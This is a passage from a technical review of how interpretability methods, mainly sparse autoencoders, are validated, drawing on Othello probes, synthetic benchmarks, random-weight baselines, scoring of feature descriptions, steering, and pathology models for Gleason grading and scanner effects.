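Li and colleagues concluded from the linear probe's errors that the network does not represent the board in a simple linear form. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported a linear code in the same network. The probes found it when they were trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether it is black. Using this code, researchers could change the network's representation of the board by adding vectors to the hidden state.

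The first linear probe failed because the direction for "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when $mp = 1$ and white when $mp = -1$. No weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ equals their product, so a linear probe can't recover the colour from these two numbers.

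So even with a complete record of the board, the researchers did not know in which terms the network represents it. A linear test can fail because the researcher tested for the wrong concept, even if that concept contains the same information as the right one.

### Features built into artificial data

Othello provides the true board but not the true directions in the hidden state. To have both, one can generate artificial hidden states from directions chosen in advance. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each hidden state as

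$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features were active at once. They then trained four designs of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. Each SAE had the right number of features and the right target for how many should be active, neither of which anyone knows for a real network.

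The usual measure of how well an SAE reproduces hidden states is explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 if the reconstruction $\hat x$ is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average. Korznikov and colleagues also compared every true direction with the most similar one in the SAE.

When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The features were possible to find, since the fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 99.9% of them.

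In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for roughly 55% of all activity, so an SAE that finds only those can explain more than half of the variance.

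### Checking the scores against known features

Researchers can also use artificial data to test the scores by which they compare SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and more realistic dataset, in which features can be correlated and some can be active only when a broader "parent" feature is. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on data of this kind and added, as controls, SAEs with random weights and a perfect SAE made from the true features. A good score should rank the perfect SAE highest and the random ones lowest.

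One of the scores, Spurious Correlation Removal, measures how much of a probe's bias disappears when the researcher deletes the SAE features most associated with gender. The probe is first trained on biased data, such as data in which all doctors are male. When the researcher deletes many features, this score is negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the score even fell during SAE training when Chanin deleted 500 features, as if training made the SAE worse. Targeted Probe Perturbation, which also deletes features and measures the effect on probes, had the same problem.

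The most reliable score in this comparison measures how well a probe can read a concept from a few features, across 113 datasets. It also supports the weakest causal claim of the scores compared, because it is evidence only that the information is present.

Chanin could not check two other scores this way because artificial hidden states come with neither text nor a language model. Scoring a feature's description requires text, and RAVEL, the benchmark for changing one attribute while leaving others alone, requires a language model that answers questions. For these two tests, researchers have had to rely mostly on cases where there should be nothing to find.

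### Partly random autoencoders

An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which contains each feature's direction. Korznikov and colleagues made three baselines by restricting one of these and training the rest normally:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when to use them.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
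- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which inputs activate a feature are random and never change. The SAE learns only the directions and the thresholds for activation.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on hidden states from Gemma-2-2B. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each of 200 features from passages that activate it, then had another run of the same model use the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the feature. Sparse probing measured how well the single best feature predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. RAVEL's Disentangle score measured causal editing.

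The best baselines came close to a trained SAE. On interpretability they reached 0.87, while the trained SAE reached 0.90, and on sparse probing the trained SAE led by 0.72 to 0.69. On causal editing the best baseline was even slightly ahead, at 0.73 to the trained SAE's 0.72. So neither a language model imitating human judgement nor a swap test clearly separated trained features from partly random ones.

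These figures take the best baseline for each score, which makes the baselines look stronger than any one of them is. The full results for the BatchTopK design, averaged over three runs, are more mixed:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
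| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Swapping everything or nothing gives a Disentangle score of about 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to failure. Causal editing separates the frozen decoder from the trained SAE. The tie comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than it may seem because training can turn its features a long way towards something meaningful. A feature with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with any direction at right angles to that start, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

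But this freedom doesn't fully explain the causal editing score, which fell only to 0.68 when Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95. That change reduces the possible similarity from 0.6 to about 0.31.

In a later layer of Gemma and a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored 0.51–0.53 on causal editing and the baselines scored 0.48–0.52. The scores were close there because even the trained SAEs showed little separation of attributes in the swap test.

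Across both models, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three runs of each SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the baselines were equally good. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs. An interpretability score of 0.90 is hard to judge without the score of a partly random SAE for comparison.

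### Transformers with random weights

Another test leaves the SAE intact and removes what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of them. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors with which a model first represents each token. A third used the weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, even if the same token had appeared before.

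A language model described 100 features from each SAE and then judged whether highlighted tokens activate each feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance.

The descriptions may well be correct in the random models too, because a random network still carries information about its input. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active features and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same active features in new directions. Real layers are also non-linear, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random non-linear layers seemed to preserve or even strengthen this structure. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on "Toronto" in a random network, even though the network has learned nothing about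 Toronto.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how a feature's activity is spread over tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that is active only on "Toronto" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight city names has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. But the control also had high entropy, because its features had no stable tokens to respond to. High entropy is therefore useful evidence for a feature only if people or models can also describe that feature.

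Swap tests can fail on random networks as well, as the perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of flexible maps in untrained language models showed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating every such comparison as a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ randomised networks and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{1 + B}.$$

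If none of 19 random networks reaches the trained network's score, $\hat p$ is 1/20, or 0.05. Like the earlier comparisons with untrained networks, this result shows that the score depends on training, but not that the label is right.

### Why descriptions score so well

Part of the problem may be how researchers score descriptions. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that is active on pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron is active on the first three animals. They compare four labels:

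| Label | Active images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The overlap is the number of images that are active and fit the label, divided by the number that are active or fit the label. It identifies the right label, whereas looking only at active images can't separate "pet" from "animal", and looking only at images that fit the label can't separate "pet" from "dog".

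Oikarinen and colleagues turn this into two tests. In the missing labels test, they randomly delete half of a concept's correct labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add labels where the concept is absent, which imitates a description that is too broad. A good scoring method should give a lower score in both tests. Only five of the 18 methods they examined passed: overlap, the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Showing people only the inputs with the highest activations, as many studies do, failed. They regard passing as necessary for a good scoring method, but not sufficient.

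Tests with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, like the one Korznikov and colleagues used, could have a similar weakness. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of passages, and its description fits those and another 4%. In a test with 50 active and 50 inactive passages, the description would wrongly fit about two of the inactive ones, for an accuracy of 98%. But in the full set, only one in five passages that fit the description would activate the feature, so the overlap would be 20%. Broad descriptions can therefore score well for both trained and random features.

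### A reply with matched random features

A forum comment in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays replies from other researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, to the first version of the study by Heap and colleagues. According to the comment, they accepted the results but thought they were partly due to how the pipeline writes and scores descriptions.

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) automatically label features inside Gemma-2-2B, then test the labels by intervening on the features. For a question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they suppress the features labelled with the original city, state or capital and amplify those for another state. For comparison, they do the same with an equal number of random features from the same layers that don't belong to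 any of the labelled groups.

The labelled features produced the intended capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, and the random ones for 0.7%. The success rates were 77.8% and 0% for naming who wrote a character's book, 41.7% and 7.6% for company founders, and 18.9% and 1.1% for painters' first names. Choosing the features with the most influence on the answer, regardless of their labels, worked for only 4.2% of the pairs of states. The effect therefore doesn't come merely from changing many features or important ones.

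The experiment is good evidence that the labels contain causal information, but some successes may be trivial. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo counted the best result from several combinations of features, and some combinations included features that directly promote the answer, such as "Austin". Amplifying those could make the model output "Austin" without changing how it represents the state. The comparison with random features shows that labelled features work better than unlabelled ones. But the random features also came from a trained dictionary and network, so the comparison doesn't show what results the same procedure would give with a partly random dictionary.

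### Annotated images that differ in one respect

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use existing human labels for images. In their main example, the SAEs decompose the image model CLIP's hidden states for photographs of birds labelled for 312 attributes.

One attribute may be split between several features. "Striped belly", for example, might have one feature for stripes and another for bellies. The method first selects the feature whose activity best matches the labels, then adds up to two more that cover cases the earlier ones miss. The concept counts as active if any feature in the group is active. The method keeps an added feature only if it improves the F1 score, one of the five scores that passed the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues.

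A group can match the labels because of something that accompanies the attribute, such as a typical background. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one attribute, for example a solid or a spotted breast, and removed failed edits by hand. Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the average change in the activity of the group for the added attribute, where switching on counts as 1 and switching off as −1. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is

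$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

Suppose that in 100 pairs, the "spotted" group switches on 40 times and off 5 times, while the "solid" group switches off 30 times and on 10 times. The score is then $0.35 - (-0.20) = 0.55$.

The score fell to almost zero for an untrained SAE and for random activity, and the matching score also clearly fell. Three older scores did not reliably separate these two cases from trained SAEs. One of them measures whether images that are close together in the original hidden states remain close in the SAE, and it was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

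Matching features to labels and testing them on edited images can also lead to different conclusions. With one SAE design, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better up to 2,048 features, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that just happens to correlate with a label, and testing on edited images helps identify some of these coincidental matches.

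The method passed an easier check than the ones that revealed problems with other scores. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with a completely untrained one, not with the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, and they did not replace CLIP itself with a randomly initialised network. Features in such a network might also respond to added spots. The method also depends on the quality of the annotations and can't test unlabelled concepts. Because the researchers change the image instead of the hidden state, a high score shows what a feature responds to, but not whether CLIP uses it.

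### Why success may not carry over to large models

Researchers construct artificial hidden states as sums of a few directions. SAEs assume that hidden states have this structure, but the assumption may hold only partly in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call their benchmark a lower-bound test. An SAE that fails even when the assumption is true is unlikely to work on a real network, but one that passes may still fail when the assumption is false.

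Making some features rarer reduced TopK's recovery from 99.9% to 43%. On SynthSAEBench, TopK was again the best of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested. But on Gemma's hidden states, partly random versions of TopK were competitive with the trained one, as was true of the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on their artificial data came from the simplified setup.

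The Othello network is a real trained network, but its task makes it unusually easy to test. The board state contains everything the network needs to find a legal move, and researchers can calculate it exactly. A language model performs many tasks, and researchers have no complete list of what it needs to represent. A test that works perfectly on Othello may therefore miss concepts in a language model or find ones that aren't there.

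Model size and the kind of data also affect whether a test can show that there is nothing to find. Heap and colleagues cite a study by Bricken and colleagues in which interpretability scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, random versions of the smallest Pythia model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed at larger sizes. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues on chess, where SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Chess may differ because single words already carry much of the meaning in language, while a chess concept such as a fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces. A researcher who validated the interpretability score on chess or on a one-layer model would have had good reason to trust it, but it would then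 have misled them on a large language model.

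## Studies that apply both tests to the same features

The published AlphaZero study reports no intervention on the vectors behind the grandmasters' puzzles. To compare the two kinds of test, researchers have to judge what a feature means and intervene on the same feature. Several groups have done this with language models, usually using another language model as the judge. In pathology, specialists can make the judgements, and images from other hospitals and scanners provide a distribution shift.

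### Two descriptions of one feature

Researchers can describe a feature by the inputs that activate it, or by what the model writes when they amplify it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared these descriptions for about 12,000 SAE features and neurons in four language models. For an input-based description, a language model summarises the texts that activate the feature most. For an output-based one, it reads a list of words, either those whose output weights best match the feature's direction or those whose scores change most when the researchers amplify the feature.

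Each description then went through two tests:

- In the input test, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the feature is more active on average in the first five. A feature that stays inactive on all ten sentences fails, so scores can fall far below 50%.
- In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues phrases such as "I think", then do the same with two random features. A judge sees all three sets of texts and has to pick the one that matches the description. Guessing gives 33%.

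These are the pass rates for SAE features from the MLPs of Llama-3.1 8B and from the hidden states that GPT-2 Small passes between layers:

| Source of the description | Llama, input test | Llama, output test | GPT-2, input test | GPT-2, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature | 56.4% | 49.6% | 44.4% | 44.1% |
| Words that match its direction | 20.2% | 48.2% | 23.7% | 42.8% |
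| Words that change when it is amplified | 25.4% | 53.1% | 25.4% | 43.4% |
| All three together | 62.7% | 51.6% | 60.4% | 47.2% |

In the main experiments, output-based descriptions beat input-based ones on the output test and lost to them on the input test, with gaps of up to 15–30 percentage points. The table shows features for which the output test hardly separated the methods. Even for these, the input-based descriptions give little information about what the features do. If the judge recognises a share $k$ of the Llama features from their descriptions and guesses on the rest, the pass rate is $k + (1-k)/3 = 0.496$, so $k$ is about 24%. For GPT-2's MLP features the pass rate was 34%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

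These averages don't show how often the two tests agree on individual features. With pass rates of 56.4% and 49.6%, anywhere from 6% to 49.6% of the Llama descriptions could have passed both tests. The two tests could therefore have agreed, on a pass or a fail, for as few as 6% of the descriptions or as many as 93%.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared the input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output-based description was a more general version of the input-based one, and for another 23, the two described different aspects that made sense together. One of these features is active in text about business competition and promotes words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. For example,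 one feature is active on notable places, organisations and events, but the words it promotes suggested self-reflection and generalisation.

Six graduate students also rated descriptions of 100 features against both the activating inputs and the amplified texts. Their ratings followed the same pattern as the automatic tests, although output-based descriptions did slightly worse than expected on the amplified texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to notice small changes spread over many texts. In a separate check, the language model did better than the human annotators at matching descriptions to texts.

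Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs for SAE features that seem dead, which an input test would discard because no text in the dataset activates them. Prompts built from these descriptions and word lists activated 62% of such features in the hidden states between layers, but only 9% of those in the MLPs. In most of the successful cases a single token was enough, so many of these features may respond to little more than a word that they also promote.

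### Detecting a concept without producing it

An SAE's encoder and decoder have separate weights. Let $e$ be a feature's weights in the encoder, $d$ its direction in the decoder and $b$ a constant. The feature's activity is

$$a = \text{ReLU}(e^\top h + b).$$

If a researcher raises this activity by $\delta$, the hidden state changes by $\delta d$. In the last layer, leaving aside a rescaling step, the score of a word $w$ with output weights $u_w$ then changes by

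$$\Delta s_w = \delta\, u_w^\top d.$$

An input-based description summarises the texts for which $a$ is large. The change in the word's score depends on $d$ and $u_w$, and $w$ need not appear in those texts. For a feature in an earlier layer, the effect also depends on what the later layers do with $d$.

Suppose a feature is active on Canadian place names, and later layers use it to choose spellings such as "colour". "Mentions of Canada" correctly describes the inputs that activate the feature. But amplifying it produces "colour" in texts on any subject, and a judge looking for mentions of Canada won't match those texts to the description. The feature has a causal effect that its name doesn't predict. Another feature with an equally accurate name could have no effect, if no later layer uses it.

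The output test amplifies a feature, which shows what the feature can do when it is unusually strong, but not whether the model would behave differently without it.

The clearest report of features that have a meaning but lack the matching effect is about neurons. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 from the texts that activate them. Later that year, according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, another group found that the neurons had no causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions. This does not quite show that the network ignores a concept people recognise, because a language model wrote the descriptions and the neurons may still influence something else.

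### Intervention scoring

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, asked whether the features that are easy to describe from their inputs are also easy to describe from their effects. To score a description $z$ of an effect, they let the model continue a prompt once normally and once with the feature amplified. They then measure how much more likely a second language model finds the description after reading the amplified text:

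$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{amplified text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big].$$

If the description has a probability of 0.01 after the normal text and 0.02 after the amplified text, that pair contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Amplifying a feature very strongly could make the model repeat one word, which would be trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust the amplification of each feature until it changes the model's next-word probabilities by a fixed average amount.

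For the inputs, they used a score called fuzzing, in which a language model reads a description of a feature and decides whether highlighted words activate it. Fuzzing is a fairly good substitute for human judgement here, since its scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings of 81 descriptions.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the two scores had a slight negative correlation, so features with poor input-based descriptions tended to have effects that were somewhat easier to describe. A researcher therefore can't use the input score to find the features with clear effects. The result doesn't show that good input-based descriptions predict effects badly, because each feature had a separate description for each score. The correlation was weak or absent in layer 41 and in early layers, where few effects were easy to describe. Features from a random SAE and shuffled descriptions both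 scored lower than the real ones.

One feature in layer 32 has a clear effect but no simple description of its inputs. Amplifying it makes the model write words associated with reputation. When a language model was given a description of the feature's inputs and asked to tell passages where the feature is active from passages where it is inactive, it scored only 0.6, where guessing gives 0.5. The feature is active where a word about reputation is likely to come next, and very different sentences can lead up to such a word. Describing these inputs would require approximating everything the model computed before that layer, while describing the effect only requires noticing which words become more common. "Reputation" is therefore an acceptable name for what the feature does, but a researcher who read only the passages that activate it most strongly might have dismissed it as meaningless.

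### Choosing features for steering

The same gap causes practical problems in steering, which changes a model's behaviour by amplifying or suppressing features. Researchers often choose the features whose activity correlates best with the behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that this choice was not the best across several steering methods and tasks. Features whose directions were similar to that of a probe for the behaviour often steered about as well as the chosen ones. Ranking by correlation may therefore miss some useful features when an SAE has split a concept into several.

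In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), researchers checked whether each feature raises the probability of the words its direction points to. They discarded the low-scoring features, then amplified the rest while Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters continued 50 prompts. The remaining features produced more words related to their concepts than those left after discarding the same number at random, so the gain doesn't come simply from having fewer features.

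*Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives an idea of how many features respond to a task but resist steering. Its selection began with a contrast between two sets of prompts,

$$C(f) = \text{share of task prompts that activate } f - \text{share of neutral prompts that activate } f,$$

and kept the 300 features with the highest values. It then dropped any that barely changed the model's output probabilities. Some of the rest still did not respond as required at the highest strength tested. This happened with 2.7% of them in layer 20 of a model with 9 billion parameters and 46% in layer 36. Paulo and colleagues found effects easier to describe in later layers, but they amplified each feature as much as necessary to reach a fixed change in the output. The two results are compatible if late features have clear effects that take more force to produce.

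### Features named after pathologists' outlines

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape and arrangement of its glands. In the Gleason system, pattern 3 has separate, well-formed glands. Pattern 4 has glands that are fused, poorly formed or cribriform (sieve-like). In pattern 5, the tumour has mostly stopped forming glands and grows in cords or solid groups, sometimes with dead tissue in the middle (comedonecrosis).

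In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) trained an SAE with 2,048 features on hidden states from UNI2-h, an image model for pathology. They trained the SAE further on 812 small tissue samples on which three pathologists had each outlined tissue structures. They named a feature after a structure if this training kept the feature as a predictor of how many pathologists had marked that structure. This produced 69 named features in six overlapping sets. A grading network takes all 2,048 features as input and predicts the Gleason pattern of each small piece of tissue.

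Zafeiriou and colleagues tested whether the grade depends on the named features by setting one group of features at a time to zero before they reached the grading network. For each group, the table shows how well it matches the pathologists' outlines and how many predictions of its own Gleason pattern disappear without it. The column on single features counts those that match the group's structure more closely than they match any other.

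| Set | Pattern | Match with outlines (AUC-ROC) | Single features that match best | Predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 3 | 0.921 | 16 of 16 | 98% |
| Cribriform glands | 4 | 0.899 | 20 of 24 | 32% |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 4 | 0.759 | 10 of 17 | 33% |
| Cords | 5 | 0.949 | 14 of 15 | 69% |
| Solid groups | 5 | 0.943 | 3 of 12 | 81% |
| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 0.719 | 1 of 5 | 65% |

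All six sets match the outlines better than chance, and removing any of them has an effect, so the two tests agree in this rough sense. But sets that match better don't necessarily have larger effects. Within pattern 4, the cribriform set matches its outlines much better than the set for poorly formed glands, though the two have almost the same effect. The comedonecrosis set is the worst match in the table, and comedonecrosis is the best match for only one of its five features. Removing those five features still eliminates 65% of the pattern 5 predictions. This is the closest the study comes to finding features with a strong effect but a doubtful name. They probably have this effect because the set shares most of its features with the set for cords, which often occur in the same tissue as comedonecrosis.

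For comparison, Zafeiriou and colleagues removed 20 random sets of unnamed features for each Gleason pattern, matched to the named features in number and in how often they are active. On 100 slides, removing all the named features for pattern 4 reduced predictions of that pattern by 54%, while removing the random sets changed them by between −8% and +12%. For all three patterns, removing the named features had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets, which would happen by chance once in 21 times for each pattern.

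This control shows that the effect depends on which 34 features are removed, but it doesn't show that their names are right. Training selected the named features because they predict structures that define the Gleason patterns, and a random feature may be just as active overall but mostly in healthy tissue. A stricter control would remove unnamed features that predict pattern 4 equally well. The named features also account for a median of 42% of all activity in tumour tissue, so setting many of them to zero may give the grading network inputs unlike any it has seen. When Zafeiriou and colleagues removed the features for well-formed glands, pattern 4 predictions rose by 52%. They suggest that the network assigns a higher pattern to tissue when the evidence for pattern 3 is removed.

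### Other hospitals and scanners

The names held up fairly well on outside data. On biopsies from another hospital, the cribriform set identified image patches with cribriform glands with an AUC-ROC of 0.849, though the 95% interval runs from 0.723 to 0.984. On 101 tissue samples not used in training, the combined pattern 5 sets scored between 0.846 and 0.919 against the markings of six pathologists. The names also don't depend on one particular set of SAE features. When Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the training seven times, including three times from newly trained SAEs, the scores of all sets except comedonecrosis changed by less than 0.01.

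Changing the scanner had a larger effect on the grades. The same biopsies were scanned on three scanners. On a common scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with the reference scanner's grades was 0.87 for one alternative scanner and 0.74 for the other. On the scanner with the lower agreement, the named features accounted for 31% of activity in tumour tissue, compared with 38% on the reference scanner. The grading network might have relied less on these features there, but their share of activity doesn't measure how much the network relied on them.

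Zafeiriou and colleagues report the effects of removal only for test slides from the same collection as the training slides for the SAE and the grading network. Nobody knows whether the cribriform features influence the grade as much at another hospital, although they still detect cribriform glands there. The pathologists in this study judged only tissue. None of them looked at what activates a feature and accepted or rejected its name, and none graded biopsies with the system's help.

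### Removing features tied to a scanner

The researchers in the Gleason study named the features they wanted the network to use, but Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, looked for features that a network should ignore. They trained an SAE with 3,840 features on hidden states from another pathology model, using 8,141 prostate tissue samples scanned on two scanners, A and B. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the scanner from these features and used its weights to rank the features from most typical of B to most typical of A. They set the features at the top of this list to zero and trained a second classifier, on images from scanner A alone, to predict whether the cancer would return within five years of surgery.

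The table shows AUC-ROC in percent. The original hidden states are those of the pathology model, without an SAE.

| Test images | Original hidden states | All SAE features | 256 removed | 3,500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 68.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Scanner B | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 69.1 |
| Another part of the prostate | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Thinner sections | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
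| Thicker sections | 58.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Longer staining | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.7 |

Removing 3,500 features raised the average over the four conditions absent from training by about 0.75 points compared with the original hidden states. Witte and colleagues conclude that suppressing features tied to how images were acquired makes predictions more robust. The evidence is weak. All the images come from one internal collection, so the experiment doesn't test whether the predictions hold up at another hospital. All four unseen conditions used scanner A, and the 340 remaining features are those at the scanner A end of the list. The gain could come from keeping features that suit this scanner, or from using a much smaller classifier. Removing 3,500 random features would help separate these explanations, but Witte and colleagues report random removal only for a measure of how the images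 cluster, not for relapse prediction.

The experiment also differs from a removal test on a finished network, because the relapse classifier was trained after the features were removed. The result shows how well relapse can be predicted without those features, but not whether a classifier with access to all the features would have used them.

To see what some features represent, Witte and colleagues inspected the images that activate them most. Features tied to a scanner often responded to the same tissue on both scanners, and some also responded to the background. No pathologist rated the features, and Witte and colleagues leave that to future work. They also describe another system, ProtoMIL, in which experts identified features for irrelevant marks such as ink or staining artefacts. Masking those features let the classifier base its predictions on the tissue.

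### Cases still missing in pathology

None of these pathology experiments reports a feature that specialists recognise but whose removal has no effect. Such features may well exist among the 69 in the Gleason study. Zafeiriou and colleagues removed whole sets, so a few of the 24 cribriform features could cause the entire effect while the others match the outlines but contribute nothing. Removing features one at a time would test this, though two features that carry the same information could each seem unnecessary when removed alone.

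The evidence for the opposite case, features that the network uses but specialists cannot name, is also incomplete. About half of the pattern 4 predictions survived the removal of every feature named for that pattern, so other features must support them. Zafeiriou and colleagues suggest that some of the evidence comes from glomeruloid glands, a pattern 4 structure that the pathologists had marked too rarely for it to get its own set. These features lack names because the training data had too few labels. No specialist has yet examined them and failed to name them, and a pathologist might recognise them immediately.
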